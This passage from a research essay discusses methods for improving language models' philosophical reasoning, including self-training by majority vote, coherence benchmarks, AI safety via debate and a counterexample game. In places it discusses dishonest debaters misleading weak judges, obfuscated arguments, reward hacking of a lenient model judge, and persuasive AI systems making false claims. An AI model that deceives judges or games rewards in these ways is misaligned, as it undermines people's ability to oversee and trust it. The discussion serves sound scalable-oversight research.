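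With β = 1, the share of responses that say "both" rises from 55% to 77%, 90% and 96% over the first three rounds, and reaches 99.5% after five. Actual training moves only part of the way at each step, but He et al. prove that the share still approaches 100% as long as the majority answer stays the same and each step increases its share.

The first vote largely decides the final answer in this example. About one time in five, "only box 2" wins it by luck. The share of responses that say "both" then drops to 31%, and "only box 2" is almost certain to win the next vote too. So if a developer trained ten copies of the model, about eight would end up consistently answering "both" and two "only box 2", although all ten started with the same mix of answers and received no new information. Smaller training steps would make such reversals rarer, but they wouldn't make the winning answer any more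 likely to be right.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that the method will help as long as the vote is right more often than a single response. This condition holds if "both" is the right answer, because the vote is then right 79% of the time and a single response 55%. It fails if "both" is wrong, because the figures are then 21% and 45%. A developer would have to know the answer already to know whether the condition holds.

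Checking answers would help where it is possible. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular false answer earns rewards and gains votes with every round, and uses tools to verify answers before choosing one by vote. A short program could list the divisors of 360 and reject a majority answer of 18, but no such program exists for the question about the boxes.

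Majority voting discards useful information about how divided the responses were. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that a majority vote reduces dozens of responses to one label, so a lead of 55 to 45 produces the same label as one of 95 to 5. Before training, someone who asked the model the same question several times could have noticed that it had no settled view. After training, they would get the same answer every time and might reasonably take this for confidence.

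### A bet that loses either way

Logical coherence is a stricter requirement because it applies across answers to different questions. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to the claim that some AI system will be conscious by 2100. In a separate conversation, it assigns 40% to the claim that some AI system will be conscious by 2100 and most philosophers will by then believe that some AI system is conscious, perhaps because the longer story is easier to imagine. These answers are incoherent, because the second claim includes the first and so can't be more probable.

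Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed in the early twentieth century that betting on inconsistent probabilities can guarantee a loss. Suppose the model buys and sells bets at the prices its probabilities imply. Somebody sells it a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if A and B are both true, and buys from it a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if A is true. The model is down 10 cents and can't win it back, because whenever its own ticket pays $1, it owes $1 on the ticket it sold.

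| What turns out to be true | Ticket the model bought | Ticket the model sold | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$0.10 |
| A but not B | 0 | −$1.00 | −$1.10 |
| Not A | 0 | 0 | −$0.10 |

The model loses money in every row. We can see that these prices are a mistake even if nobody can ever settle whether an AI system is conscious, which is a rare advantage in philosophy. Preferences can be inconsistent in a similar way. If a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and would pay a little for each improvement, somebody could charge it for a series of swaps that left it with the option it started with.

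### Measuring coherence

Cooper and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea, called ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains). Separate copies of the same model answer related conceptual questions with probabilities or preference orderings, and the benchmark tests whether the answers satisfy a constraint such as P(A) ≥ P(A and B). Language models generated nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated process filtered them. The team then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the benchmark's composite index of conceptual reasoning.

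A score of 100 means perfect consistency, and random guessing would score 0. In August 2026, the best models were still well below 100, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when any model would reach 100. They consider a model's inconsistency on a set of questions a good reason not to trust its reasoning about those questions by default. A model's score on the composite index is a poor measure of its consistency, because ACCoRD makes up only a fifth of the index.

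Asking separate copies stops a model from adjusting its second answer to fit its first, but low agreement between samples can then look like incoherence. Suppose a model's answers average 45% for A and 40% for A and B together, which is coherent, but each answer varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single pair of answers would then rate A and B together as more likely than A 36% of the time. Averaging 25 answers to each question would reduce this to about 4%. A model that still made the error after averaging would have a real contradiction in its views, and a developer would probably want to treat that differently from inconsistent sampling.

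A developer could also use such constraints as a reward, since a program can check them. But a model might learn to satisfy them without getting better at philosophy. It could refuse to answer, as GPT-4 did in whole or part for 18% of ACCoRD's items, although a trainer can penalize refusals. It could also adopt a simple, rigid outlook and derive every answer from it. A fanatic who decides everything by one rule has far fewer chances to contradict himself than a thoughtful person who finds several moral theories plausible.

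### Labels that predict one another

Consistency can also find right answers, at least in subjects where a model already has most of the knowledge it needs. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. It starts from a set of unlabelled claims, such as "San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston", and looks for the assignment of "true" and "false" that makes the labels most predictable from one another. For a set of labelled claims *D*, the score is

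$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims}\big) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a claim, *y*ᵢ is its label, and *P*_θ is the probability the model assigns to that label given the other labeled claims. 𝓘 counts simple contradictions, such as labeling two different answers to the same sum as true, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step. It starts by giving random labels to about eight claims. Then it picks another claim, adds the label the model rates most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also accepts many changes that lower the score, which makes it less likely to get stuck, but it accepts fewer of them as the search continues. The developer then trains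 the model on the resulting labels.

The table compares the accuracy of models trained on these labels with that of models trained on correct ones.

| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained on its own coherent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |

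That result is remarkable for a method that uses no correct answers. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of it, so they repeated the experiment on copies of the data with the labels deleted. On a fourth task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses, the method reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from individual people. They also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model built this way. On scores from a reward model for the larger Claude 4 Opus, the assistant did about as well overall as one trained on human labels, but worse at mathematics and coding.

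The blog posts also show that consistent labels can be wrong. Five people tried the same task, and their labels were perfectly consistent, in that they never said each of two authors was more likely than the other to be the man. But they were right only 60% of the time.

The method fails completely when the model doesn't already associate the right answer with the question. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then tested whether the method could identify which poems this reader would prefer. It did no better than guessing. The reader's taste is coherent, but so are countless others, and nothing in the model favored this one.

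So the success elsewhere comes from what the model learned before the search began. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats this method, debate and several others as ways of finding the set of behaviours that is most likely as a whole under the pretrained model. It describes the full training process as semi-supervised, even though the search uses no labels. Human writing about arithmetic is mostly correct, so the most natural way to sort sums into two groups is by whether they are right.

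### The most predictable philosopher

What would the method find in philosophy? Consider just two claims, that God exists and that human beings are entirely physical. Suppose the model expects atheists to accept the second claim 90% of the time, and expects people who accept the second claim to be atheists equally often. Suppose it also expects theists to reject the second claim 85% of the time, and expects those who reject it to be theists just as often. The sums of log-probabilities, where closer to zero is better, are then as follows. (The percentages are invented.)

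| God exists | Humans are entirely physical | Score |
|---|---|---|
| False | True | −0.21 |
| True | False | −0.33 |
| True | True | −4.20 |
| False | False | −4.20 |

The method would choose the first row, because atheism and physicalism predict each other slightly better than their opposites do. It would give the third row a very low score because few people hold that combination of views. But the third row contains no contradiction, and it is roughly the view of Peter van Inwagen, a well-known Christian philosopher who thinks that human beings are material things. Shi and Haupt had language models impersonate philosophers and found that the models exaggerate how neatly philosophers' opinions line up, so the method would probably favour stereotypes even more strongly than the published record does.

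Wen and colleagues also compared their labels with randomly corrupted ones of the same accuracy, and models did much better with theirs. They suspect this is because their labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the mistakes remaining in those labels also fit that understanding. An answer key would expose such mistakes in arithmetic, but in philosophy they would be the hardest to notice, because the model's other answers would all support them.

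### Coherence as the method of ethics

Philosophers might answer that they have been using coherence all along. John Rawls proposed justifying a theory of justice by adjusting principles and judgments to fit each other, a method he named reflective equilibrium. He wanted people to start from their considered judgments, those they hold with some confidence and in conditions that favour clear thinking. Norman Daniels extended this to wide reflective equilibrium, in which the principles and judgments must also fit everything else people have reason to believe, for example about psychology or what a person is.

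On this view, ethical reasoning works by searching for coherence, not just by testing finished theories for it. Carlsmith adds that intuitions get substantial but limited weight, and that the simplicity and appeal of the principles also count. He recommends letting AI systems look for their own equilibrium in a safely contained setting and studying where they end up.

The standard objection, which Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath have pressed, is that incompatible systems can each be in perfect equilibrium. A utilitarian, who thinks people should always do what produces the most well-being, and a Kantian, who thinks nobody may ever use a person merely as a means, could both reach it.

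| Question | Utilitarian | Kantian |
|---|---|---|
| May a surgeon secretly kill one patient to save five others with his organs, if nobody will ever find out? | Yes | No |
| May you lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding? | Yes | No, according to Kant himself |
| Why do many people feel otherwise? | A horror of killing patients and a dislike of lying are useful habits | People are right that saving lives matters, but wrong to think it permits any means |

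A utilitarian and a Kantian can each apply one principle to every case and explain away the intuitions that don't fit. Both could give probabilities for a thousand moral claims without violating any constraint of the kind ACCoRD tests. Reading about psychology may move them, as Daniels would hope, but neither has to give up his principle. The utilitarian can treat evidence that moral feelings are unreliable as a reason to ignore them, and the Kantian can say that his principle never rested on feelings. Bentham's Bulldog has the same worry about very capable AI systems, because reasoning may only make a thinker's beliefs more coherent without correcting wrong starting points.

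### Giving starting judgments their own weight

Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that considered judgments have some credibility apart from how well they fit together. The judgment that it is wrong to torture someone for fun, for example, is convincing before anybody has found a principle to explain it. If such judgments are evidence, a system of beliefs that has to reject many of them is worse than one that keeps them, however coherent both are.

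The philosopher C. I. Lewis used the example of witnesses to explain how agreement can be evidence. If several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it becomes credible, provided that each of them is at least slightly more likely to tell it if it is true. Similarly, suppose that each of *n* independent judgments is *L* times as likely to occur if a moral theory is true as it is if the theory is false. Together they multiply the odds in favour of the theory by *L*ⁿ. If *L* is 1.2, ten judgments multiply the odds by about 6, but if *L* is 1, the odds stay the same no matter how many judgments there are or how well they fit together.

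This reply seems right, and it deals well with arbitrary systems like the one built on poems about the sun. It is less helpful with the utilitarian and the Kantian, because both start from strong judgments: the utilitarian that suffering is bad no matter whose it is, and the Kantian that the surgeon is a murderer. Choosing between them requires deciding how much weight each judgment deserves, which can't be determined by consistency alone.

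A language model's starting judgments come mostly from human writing and later training, so a thousand moral intuitions from a model are far from a thousand independent pieces of evidence. The model may call the surgeon's act wrong because almost everyone who writes about the case does. Its intuitions are therefore a fair record of what people think, but they can also reproduce people's mistakes.

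This is less of a drawback for Carlsmith's purposes. If the aim is reasoning that people would endorse on reflection, human judgments are the right place to start, and working out how to reconcile them is a large part of the task. A developer could hold fixed the judgments people are most sure of, weight them heavily, and reward a model for making its other answers consistent with them. The model would still have to resolve conflicts the way people would, and there are usually several ways to resolve them.

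### What a contradiction proves

The model that gave A 30% and gave A and B together 40% has made a mistake, but the contradiction doesn't show where. The model could raise the first number, lower the second or change both. De Finetti found a way to choose that is safe whatever the truth is. His method scores each probability by its squared distance from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false, so lower totals are better. The table compares the original answers with two repairs.

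| What turns out to be true | Original answers (30%, 40%) | Both moved to 35% | Second lowered to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.850 | 0.845 | 0.980 |
| A but not B | 0.650 | 0.545 | 0.580 |
| Not A | 0.250 | 0.245 | 0.180 |

Moving both answers to 35% improves the score in every row. Lowering only the second answer also removes the contradiction, but makes the model less accurate if A and B are both true. A reward based only on whether the constraint holds would score both repairs equally.

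The guaranteed improvement is small, only 0.005 in two of the three rows. Most of the error remains because it comes from the model's uncertainty about whether AI systems will be conscious. Moving both numbers to 35% also implies that B is certain if A is true. That probably conflicts with the model's other answers, so a proper repair would have to adjust many answers at once.

De Finetti's method can't improve the utilitarian's answers or the Kantian's, because each one's answers are already consistent. If the utilitarian is 97% sure that the surgeon may kill the patient, the Kantian is 98% sure that he may not, and there is a right answer, then one of them is almost certain of something false. Finding out which one would take an argument that one of them couldn't answer.

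## Debate and counterexamples between models

A developer could have models look for such an argument. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two copies of a model to argue against each other in front of a judge, who may be much less capable than they are. The hope is that the judge doesn't have to work out the answer alone, because each debater is rewarded for exposing the other's mistakes.

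### How the game works

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a person reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. The judge's instructions can be as simple as choosing the debater that said the most useful true thing. Both debaters may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either to defend a falsehood. After training, the developer can skip the debate and use the model's opening answer.

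The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true, but a counting problem shows how it could be true. There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million, too many for a judge to count by hand. Suppose a debater, Alice, says there are 78,500. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong half. Alice then has to split that half, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and whether that number is prime. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no wrong half to point to.

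A short debate can therefore stand in for an enormous calculation, provided that the debaters can do the calculation themselves. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) similarly describes debate as eventually zooming in on a claim that is easy to verify. In the mathematical version, Alice wins on a question *q* if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$$

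In a debate between Alice and Bob, Alice has a winning strategy if she has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₁), she has an answer (*x*₂), and so on until the judge's verdict *H* favours her. A judge who can only do quick calculations can in theory settle much harder questions this way than by checking one debater's proof. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that, for problems with a suitable debate protocol, the debater with the correct answer can always expect the larger reward, even with limited computing time. But these results assume that there is a correct answer and that the judge can get the last step right.

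### One dispute followed to its last step

Two models, Alice and Bob, might debate whether a surgeon may secretly kill one patient to save five. Alice argues, as a utilitarian would, that he may. Bob could reply that people would stop trusting hospitals. That reply fails quickly because, in the question, nobody will ever find out, and the judge can confirm this by rereading it. So Bob appeals instead to the Kantian principle against using a person merely as a means.

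Alice attacks this principle with a case that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 1985. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track that loops back to the main one. A large man is standing on the side track, and his body would stop the trolley. If he weren't there, the trolley would come round the loop and kill the five, so they survive only because it hits him. Alice says that if the bystander may turn the trolley, it is sometimes permissible to use someone's death as a means. Bob answers that the bystander may not turn it.

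By now Alice and Bob agree about the tracks, the trolley and what would follow if turning it were permissible. The judge only has to decide whether turning the trolley is wrong, and can't look up or calculate the answer. Thomson thought that a bit of extra track couldn't make a major moral difference. Other philosophers think it does, because without the loop the man's death would be a side effect.

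The debate was still useful, because Alice and Bob ruled out the argument about trust in hospitals and found a specific case they disagree about. But if 60% of judges would let the bystander turn the trolley, Alice wins about 60% of the time, and training on these verdicts rewards her side because an intuition is popular.

Where the debate ends also matters. In the prime-counting debate, every path through Alice's false counts ends at a mistake the judge can check. In the moral debate, Alice would like to end on the looped-track case, where many people share her intuition. Bob would rather end on a case where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge, which most people think is wrong. A well-trained debater would learn which cases persuade which judges.

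Losing on one case also doesn't have to refute a moral theory. A single wrong count makes Alice's total wrong, but a Kantian can accept an unwelcome verdict about the looped track because the principle fits so many other judgments. Irving and colleagues aren't sure that debate, which follows one line of argument, gives the right result when people have to weigh several considerations informally. They add that someone could reasonably trust debate to tell cats from dogs but doubt it for complex moral questions, since people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also raises the question of whether lying is really harder outside subjects where people can easily check the facts.

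Irving and colleagues include a provision that suits philosophy. A debater may say that it can't settle the question, and the judge should reward this if the debater successfully argues that ignorance is justified. Alice could say that the dispute depends on the looped track and that she knows of no argument that decides it, and Bob would have to produce one to beat her. That would often be the most honest outcome. A developer would have to make sure that "I can't settle this" didn't become the winning answer to every question.

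### Debates with an answer key

Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment with an image classifier as the judge. It could identify a handwritten digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. When two opponents who could see the whole digit chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the honest side won 88.9% of the time.

The best-known experiment with language is by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used difficult questions about science-fiction stories several thousand words long, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story. They argued for opposite answers over three rounds, in statements of up to 150 words, and could quote the story. A program marked each quotation as genuine or not. For comparison, Khan and colleagues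 tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the model.

| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser, assigned the wrong answer half the time | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

Model judges that could read the story scored 92.5%, so the debates closed most of the gap. Human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they answered 94% of those correctly. Most encouragingly, as Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive debaters, the judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Selecting for more persuasive single advisers made the judges less accurate.

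Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether this holds when the judge can see everything. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and the same or weaker models as judges. Debate again beat consultancy everywhere. The more important comparison is with a judge that answers the question without a debate. Debate clearly helped all but the weakest judge when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On text questions where nothing was hidden, it helped one of the two middling judges slightly and made no significant difference to the other. It made both the weakest judge and the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters, worse.

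Kenton and colleagues also studied models that choose which answer to defend, as they would in training. When the model was the judge's only adviser, the judge was about equally convinced by right and wrong answers. When an opponent argued against the model, the judge caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. That seems a good tradeoff for a training signal, since developers want to avoid rewarding a model's confident mistakes.

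Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither used reinforcement learning to train the debaters to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that such training made judges more accurate. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Lang, Huang and Li reported that debate also helps when a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still relies on the experiments of 2023 and 2024 to compare debate with consultancy. It adds that when people questioned a single human adviser, many of their errors came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. So the case for having an opponent is fairly strong where somebody already has the correct answers.

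### When nobody has the story

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debaters had read the story and the judge hadn't, so the debate worked by passing information to the judge. In a debate about Newcomb's problem, the judge already knows everything the debaters know about the boxes, the Being and the money. No text shows who is right, and a debater arguing for two-boxing is no better placed to know than one arguing against it.

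Khan and colleagues also say that without a way to verify quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct. They expect useful debates in other subjects to depend on evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. In philosophy, a program could verify that Nozick wrote a particular sentence, but this would rarely settle the question being debated.

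The questions where Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judge are closer to philosophy, and debate helped little on them. Even these questions had right answers, and the debating model usually knew them. When it could choose which side to argue on the text questions of this kind, it chose the right one 84% of the time.

The lack of an answer key also makes debate results hard to interpret. Khan and colleagues converted win rates into Elo ratings, which are the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. They gave each debater one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the incorrect one, and the gap between the two measured how much the truth helped. A developer could do the same for "take both boxes" and "take only box 2". Suppose two-boxing came out 100 points ahead, meaning it would win 64% of debates between equally good debaters. The ratings would not show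 whether it led because it is right, as two-boxers would say, or because the dominance argument is easy to state in 150 words and takes longer to answer, as one-boxers would say.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Even when there is a right answer, an honest debater may be unable to show where a dishonest argument goes wrong. Beth Barnes described this problem, usually called obfuscated arguments, in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) explains it with an example about prime numbers.

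Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes, and Alice falsely claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers that could be its smaller prime factor into 100 ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 100 statements is false. Bob can quickly test whether the number is prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take longer than the age of the universe. So he knows that Alice is wrong but not which statement is false. If he has to challenge one range and guesses, he picks a true statement 99 times out of 100 and loses the debate. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, but she doesn't need to know that to mislead the judge.

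In the new protocol, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob only has to assign each part a probability. He might give each of the 100 statements a 99% chance of being true. The chances of error then add up to 100%, as they should if exactly one statement is false, and he never has to say which. His probabilities only need to be good enough that Alice, with similar computing power, can't tell them apart from the truth. In the proof's outline, if Alice hides the mistake again in the next round, Bob's probability for a part is off by at most 1/*q*², where *q* is the number of parts. With 100 parts, that is at most one in 10,000 for each part and one in 100 altogether. The guarantee also assumes that small changes in the probabilities don't reverse the conclusion.

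An old example of this kind of argument comes from Anselm of Canterbury, who argued in the eleventh century that God must exist, because a being than which nothing greater can be conceived would be less great if it existed only in the mind. Many philosophers are sure that the argument fails but disagree about where. Kant said that existence isn't a property that makes something greater, while others doubt that the idea of such a being is coherent. Gaunilo, a monk who replied to Anselm at the time, pointed out that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island, but he didn't identify a faulty step. He might have lost a debate whose rules required him to challenge one premise.

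An estimator could express his position by giving each premise, say, an 80% probability and the conclusion a low one. But the judge still needs some way to check these probabilities. In the number example, the judge can check them against the factor, which exists whether or not anyone finds it. In Anselm's argument, the debaters would end up at a premise such as "it is greater to exist in reality than only in the mind", and the judge would again have to rely on intuition.

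Cooper and colleagues think obfuscated arguments are at least as much of a problem in philosophy as elsewhere, which is partly why they included the clarity score in their rubric. The score should help with arguments that hide a mistake behind obscure terminology. It wouldn't catch Anselm's ontological argument, which is readable and only a short paragraph long.

They nevertheless see their project as a way of making AI systems better at debating conceptual questions, because philosophy has no clear alternative except doing without AI. They say that where people agree on what makes an answer true, a powerful AI system aligned with human aims could in principle reach correct judgments without anyone overseeing its reasoning, but in philosophy people have to judge the arguments at some point. This is a good reason to study debate, but it doesn't make the judges any better. A developer may do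 best to use debate to find mistakes and leave it out of the reward, as Wei Dai would do with plausibility.

### The Counterexample Game

In one kind of philosophical exchange, one person proposes a definition, another gives a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition, which the other then tries to counter again. This exchange is simple enough to repeat thousands of times. In Plato's *Republic*, for example, Cephalus suggests that justice means paying one's debts, and Socrates asks about a friend who lends someone a weapon, goes mad and wants it back. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models carry out this kind of exchange with 20 everyday concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, including friend, weed, to lie and to forgive.

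Drucker, a philosopher, started each chain with a simple definition, such as that a friend is a person you like who also likes you. One instance of a model described a realistic case that the definition got wrong, and another instance revised the definition. The second instance was instructed not to change the subject, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions. Then the cycle started again. In 120 chains of 50 rounds, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns in random order. In another 120 chains of ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 took every step. In half of the chains, the models could see all the earlier counterexamples and repairs, but this made hardly any difference.

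Five people, the two authors and three philosophy graduate students, rated 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the Opus chains. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same counterexamples.

Some cases were easy. One definition of a game was "an activity done for fun", and everybody, including Opus, accepted the counterexample of a stressed professional who doesn't enjoy playing poker. Another counterexample, to the idea that neighbours live close together, was a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away. Everybody rejected it because two miles can be close in the countryside.

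The definition of a game changed after the poker player example, and the next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game, and the fifth thought it plausible to call it one. Opus accepted the counterexample on the grounds that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all call make-believe a game. After two rounds, the exchange had reached the same kind of disagreement as the debate about the looped track. The people were reporting how they use a word, while Opus appealed to authorities about how others use it.

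The people also disagreed with one another. Drucker and Mahowald measured this with Cohen's κ, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is how often two raters agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how many counterexamples each of them accepts. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the ten pairs of people, κ ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. The pair with the lowest κ agreed on 57% of the counterexamples, compared with about 52% expected by chance. Opus's κ was between 0.23 and 0.46 with individual people, and 0.42 with the majority of them. So Opus agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, and differed mainly in accepting more counterexamples.

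### Longer definitions, fewer good objections

Opus 4.5 also rated samples from the long chains, in which the three other models took turns.

| | At the start | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, out of 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Counterexamples that Opus accepted | 48% | 9% |

The definitions seem to have improved only a little, even though the share of valid counterexamples fell and a perfect definition would have none. Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose modestly in the first two rounds and then stopped rising, and the later definitions read like lists of special cases.

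The set-up probably contributes to this. Every round requires one instance of the model to produce a counterexample, even when the definition may already handle every case it can think of, and another instance to repair the definition in response. A bad objection therefore lengthens the definition with an unnecessary clause, which gives the next critic more to attack. A human philosopher would often reply that the objection is mistaken and leave the definition alone. Letting the critic pass and the defender refuse to revise would make the game more like debate, and might keep the definitions shorter.

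When Opus played both parts, 36% of its counterexamples were accepted overall, compared with 21% in the mixed chains. The share fell from 69% for the first counterexample in a chain to between 17% and 30% in the second half. Some concepts were consistently easier to attack than others. Opus accepted 55% of the counterexamples to definitions of a neighbour but 12% of those to definitions of a mistake.

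All these percentages depend on a lenient judge. The five people gave 300 verdicts in total, and the published figures are enough to calculate how these compared with Opus's.

| | Opus accepted | Opus rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepted | 84 | 12 |
| The person rejected | 96 | 108 |

A human rater agreed with Opus 47% of the time when it accepted a counterexample and 90% of the time when it rejected one. Drucker and Mahowald therefore suggest reading Opus's figures as upper limits on what people would accept. If people accepted about half as many as Opus did throughout, as in the sample, the 48% would become roughly 26% and the 9% roughly 5%, which is still about a fivefold decline. That correction is crude, because the sample came from the first few rounds of a different set of chains, and Opus may be more or less lenient with a 95-word definition than with a short one. Its leniency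 could also have inflated the accuracy ratings, though nobody checked those.

Opus's leniency is a more serious problem for training. A critic rewarded whenever Opus accepted its counterexample would get more than half of its rewards for cases that a typical human rater rejects, and reward hacking would increase that share. The problem may be fairly easy to reduce, because Opus and the human raters broadly agreed about which counterexamples were important (their scores correlated at 0.59). A developer could set a higher bar for acceptance or train the judge on some human verdicts, though the low agreement among the human raters would remain.

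It is also unclear how far the results apply to current models. The 50-round chains relied partly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were already old, and Opus 4.5 played only ten rounds. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 neither played nor judged. Newer models are much better at rating philosophical critiques, so they might well find better counterexamples and recognize bad ones more often. Drucker and Mahowald also did not have people play the game for 50 rounds. Philosophers have improved their theories of causation over decades, but a graduate student who had to produce a new counterexample every few minutes might also start adding clauses.

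### Winning people over

Debate needs judges who are swayed more by good arguments than by skilful persuasion, and models have become very good at persuading. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 15 minutes with an AI or a human arguing for it, and rated it again. For comparison, some participants had an unrelated chat instead.

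The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international tournament. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems by 4.6 points more. When 43 of the debaters returned after studying the AI system that had beaten them, the gap was still 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised about 7 pence more per person and Claude raised about 21 pence more.

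The AI systems were probably more persuasive because they presented more material. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems were no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75). People also hardly noticed falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

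These conversations had no opponent, so they are closer to consultancy than to debate. An opponent could have pointed out the false claims, which is why Irving and colleagues want one. Two copies of the same model would also be equally fluent, so neither would have the advantage that the AI systems had over the human debaters. The results still support strict word limits like those in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Without limits, both debaters might learn to make 40 claims in the hope that the other couldn't answer them all. Irving and colleagues' rule that refuting one claim is enough would discourage this if the judge follows it. But they suspect that judges may find the rule unnatural and keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the debater who made it has been caught misleading them about another.

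On philosophical questions, the opponent has fewer ways to refute an argument. It can still correct a false statistic or a misquotation. But if Alice describes the looped track vividly and gives the five people names and children, Bob can object to the rhetoric, but he can't show that the judge's sympathy is an error.

### What a verdict is worth

The value of a verdict as evidence depends on how often the right answer wins. If it wins a share *w* of debates, whichever answer is right, a verdict multiplies the odds in favour of the winning answer by *w*/(1 − *w*). For the human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates, *w* was 0.88, so a verdict multiplied the odds by about seven. For the model judges it was 0.76, which gives a factor of about three. Nobody can measure *w* for Newcomb's problem. If two-boxing would win 64% of debates whether or not it was right, because the case for it is catchy,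 a verdict in its favour wouldn't change the odds.

A developer can still rule out some bad reasons for a verdict. Khan and colleagues had debaters swap sides, which shows whether a win came from the debater or from the answer. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, because if every new statement still changes it at the end, the debate hasn't worked. Developers could also record what judges thought before the debate. If one-boxers vote for one-boxing and two-boxers for two-boxing, the result is no more informative than a poll. A debate that moved many committed one-boxers to two-boxing, and few two-boxers the other way, would be more interesting.

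Even then, the timing of the verdict matters. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. People may have forgotten what they had read, so the drop doesn't show that they reconsidered and rejected it. But if the aim is philosophy that people would endorse on reflection, a verdict given minutes after a debate is a doubtful training signal. A developer could ask the judges for a second verdict some months later and reward only the arguments that still convinced them. This would be slow, and the judges would probably need to reread the debate first.

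## Transfer from checkable subjects and successive generations of graders

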